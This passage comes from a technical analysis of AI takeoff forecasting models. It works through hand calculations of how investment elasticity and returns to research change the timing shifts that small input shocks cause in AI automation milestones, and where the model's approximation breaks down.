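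| Counting compute for experiments | About 1 year |

Only about two of the five years came from new parameter and input values. The rest came mainly from changes to how the model worked.

Less evidence about sensitivity is available for the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the published parameter-importance analysis as "superficial". Epoch AI also reran all 10,000 samples with more aggressive assumptions about the compute needed for full automation, keeping everything else the same. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* explains that he relied on simulation because he knew of no simple formula for how long the transition would take.

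In Davidson's report, rising human investment speeds up software and hardware research more than AI does until AI can automate about 25% of cognitive tasks. For spending on compute, the crossover is at about 45%. As a rough guide, then, the date of an early milestone depends mostly on assumptions about investment, while assumptions about automation matter more for later ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that nobody has systematically replicated either Bio Anchors or Davidson's model.

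### What moves the shift

A parameter that greatly changes the arrival date may barely change how far a shock shifts it. Raising β to 0.9 in METR's model delays 99% automation by about two years, but a lasting 5% step then shifts the date by 28 days instead of 27, if staff grow at the same rate as compute.

The next table uses the simpler model behind the hand formulas. The starting case has inputs growing 2.6-fold a year, λ = β = 1, no investment response, and a milestone at 10,000 times today's effective compute. Each of the other rows changes one assumption, and both shocks begin today.

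| Case | Years to arrival | Shift from a lasting 5% step | Shift from a one-year 5% pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4.8 | 19 days | 4 hours |
| Milestone ten times harder | 6.0 | 19 days | 1 hour |
| λ/β = 2 (β = 0.5) | 3.2 | 18 days | 22 hours |
| Inputs grow 2-fold a year | 6.6 | 26 days | 3 hours |
| η = 0.4 | 4.8 | About 2½ months | 3 days |

The investment elasticity, η, has no effect on the baseline arrival date in this setup, because investors respond only to differences from the baseline. But it changes both shifts more than any other parameter does. An analyst who chose which parameters to study by how much they change the baseline date would leave η out.

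The milestone's difficulty and the returns to research barely change how far a step shifts the arrival date, as the step formula predicts. They do change the shift from a pulse, mainly by moving the milestone closer to or further from the pulse.

Assumptions about diminishing returns can change the effect of a temporary shock more than they change the arrival date. The *AI 2027* timelines model implicitly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder as software improves. Correcting this accounts for part of the two years in the table above. Suppose a shock makes software research 5% faster for a year, while software grows fivefold a year and effective compute 13-fold. Without diminishing returns, software gains a permanent lead of 5% of ln 5, or 0.08 in log terms. Dividing by ln 13, the yearly log growth in effective compute, shows that every later milestone arrives 11 or 12 days sooner.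 With diminishing returns, that lead fades within a few years.

### A grid for a one-year pulse

One can calculate by hand how η and λ/β change the effect of a pulse. The pulse raises all inputs by 5% for a year, which includes any response from investors during that year, and the milestone arrives five years after the pulse ends. Inputs otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year. λ is 1 throughout, so β values of 2, 1 and 0.5 give λ/β values of 0.5, 1 and 2.

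Take η = 0.2 and λ/β = 2:

1. The pulse raises the running total of research by 3.1%. Software efficiency is the total raised to the power 1/β, here its square, so software is 6.2% ahead (0.061 in logarithms).
2. Investors respond, which makes the lead in effective compute 0.061 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 0.076.
3. ln E grows by 0.9555 × (1 + 2), or 2.87 a year, so a milestone just after the pulse would come 0.076 ÷ 2.87 years early, which is 9.7 days.
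4. By the decay formula for leads, the lead shrinks at 0.9555 × (1 − 2 × 0.2/0.8), or 0.48 a year. After five years 9% of it is left, and the shift is 21 hours.

The same steps fill the other cells:

| η | λ/β = 0.5 | λ/β = 1 | λ/β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 0.2 | 2 hours | 5 hours | 21 hours |
| 0.4 | 6 hours | 2 days | About 2 months |
| 0.5 | 17 hours | 12 days | Formula fails |
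| 0.6 | 3 days | About 5 months | Formula fails |
| *Critical η* | *0.67* | *0.50* | *0.33* |

Changing the returns to research hardly affects the shift when η is 0, but when η is 0.4, the same change increases the shift from six hours to two months.

At the critical η, the shift is 12 days in every column. A lasting 3.1% rise in inputs gives the same shift, ln(1.031) ÷ 0.9555 ≈ 0.032 years.

The right-hand column may be the least likely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that estimates of the returns come from years when compute was growing rapidly. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, bring large gains only at high levels of training compute. Some of the gains attributed to software may therefore have depended on more chips, which would make the estimates too high.

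#### Where the approximation fails

The decay formula assumes a small lead. If x is the natural logarithm of the lead in software, the software law and the spending rule together give

dx/dt = g_S × (e^(cx) − 1), where c = λη/(1 − η) − β

and the formula replaces e^(cx) − 1 with cx. The exact equation has a solution too: the quantity 1 − e^(−cx) changes at the constant rate c × g_S.

For λ = β = 1 and η = 0.6, c is 0.5. The decay formula gives a shift of 158 days. The exact solution gives 140 days because it accounts for the shocked run arriving earlier, when its lead has had less time to grow. "About 5 months" is therefore a fair estimate.

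But if the milestone were further away, the exact solution would break down. The quantity 1 − e^(−cx) starts at 0.015 and grows at a continuous rate of 48% a year, so it reaches 1 after 8.8 years, when the lead becomes infinite. In the model, a one-year 5% pulse would by then have produced unlimited AI. With λ/β = 2 and η = 0.5, this happens 3.7 years after the pulse, before the milestone was due, so that cell has no number.

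This happens because the spending rule has no ceiling, whereas real investors have limited money and chip factories have limited capacity. A simulation that allows η to exceed its critical value needs a cap on spending, and the cap will then largely determine the shift.

#### How many draws run away

METR's ranges for λ and β make it possible to work out how often this happens. A lead grows when β is below λη/(1 − η). At η = 0.4 and λ = 0.9, that means β below 0.6. METR draws β from a triangular distribution between 0.3 and 1, and if the peak is in the middle, 37% of draws fall below 0.6. The calculation for other values of η, averaged over λ, gives:

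| η | Share of draws in which a lead grows |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | None |
| 0.3 | 3% |
| 0.36 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 95% |

Past spending gave a rough upper limit of 0.36 for η. At that value, the lead grows in about one draw in six and fades in the rest. The mean shift would depend almost entirely on the cap the analyst chose for the draws in which the lead grows, but the median wouldn't, since it falls among draws whose lead fades. At η = 0.4, a draw in the middle of both ranges gives a shift of about a week. An analyst who lets η vary should therefore report both the median shift and the share of draws in which the lead was still growing when the milestone arrived.
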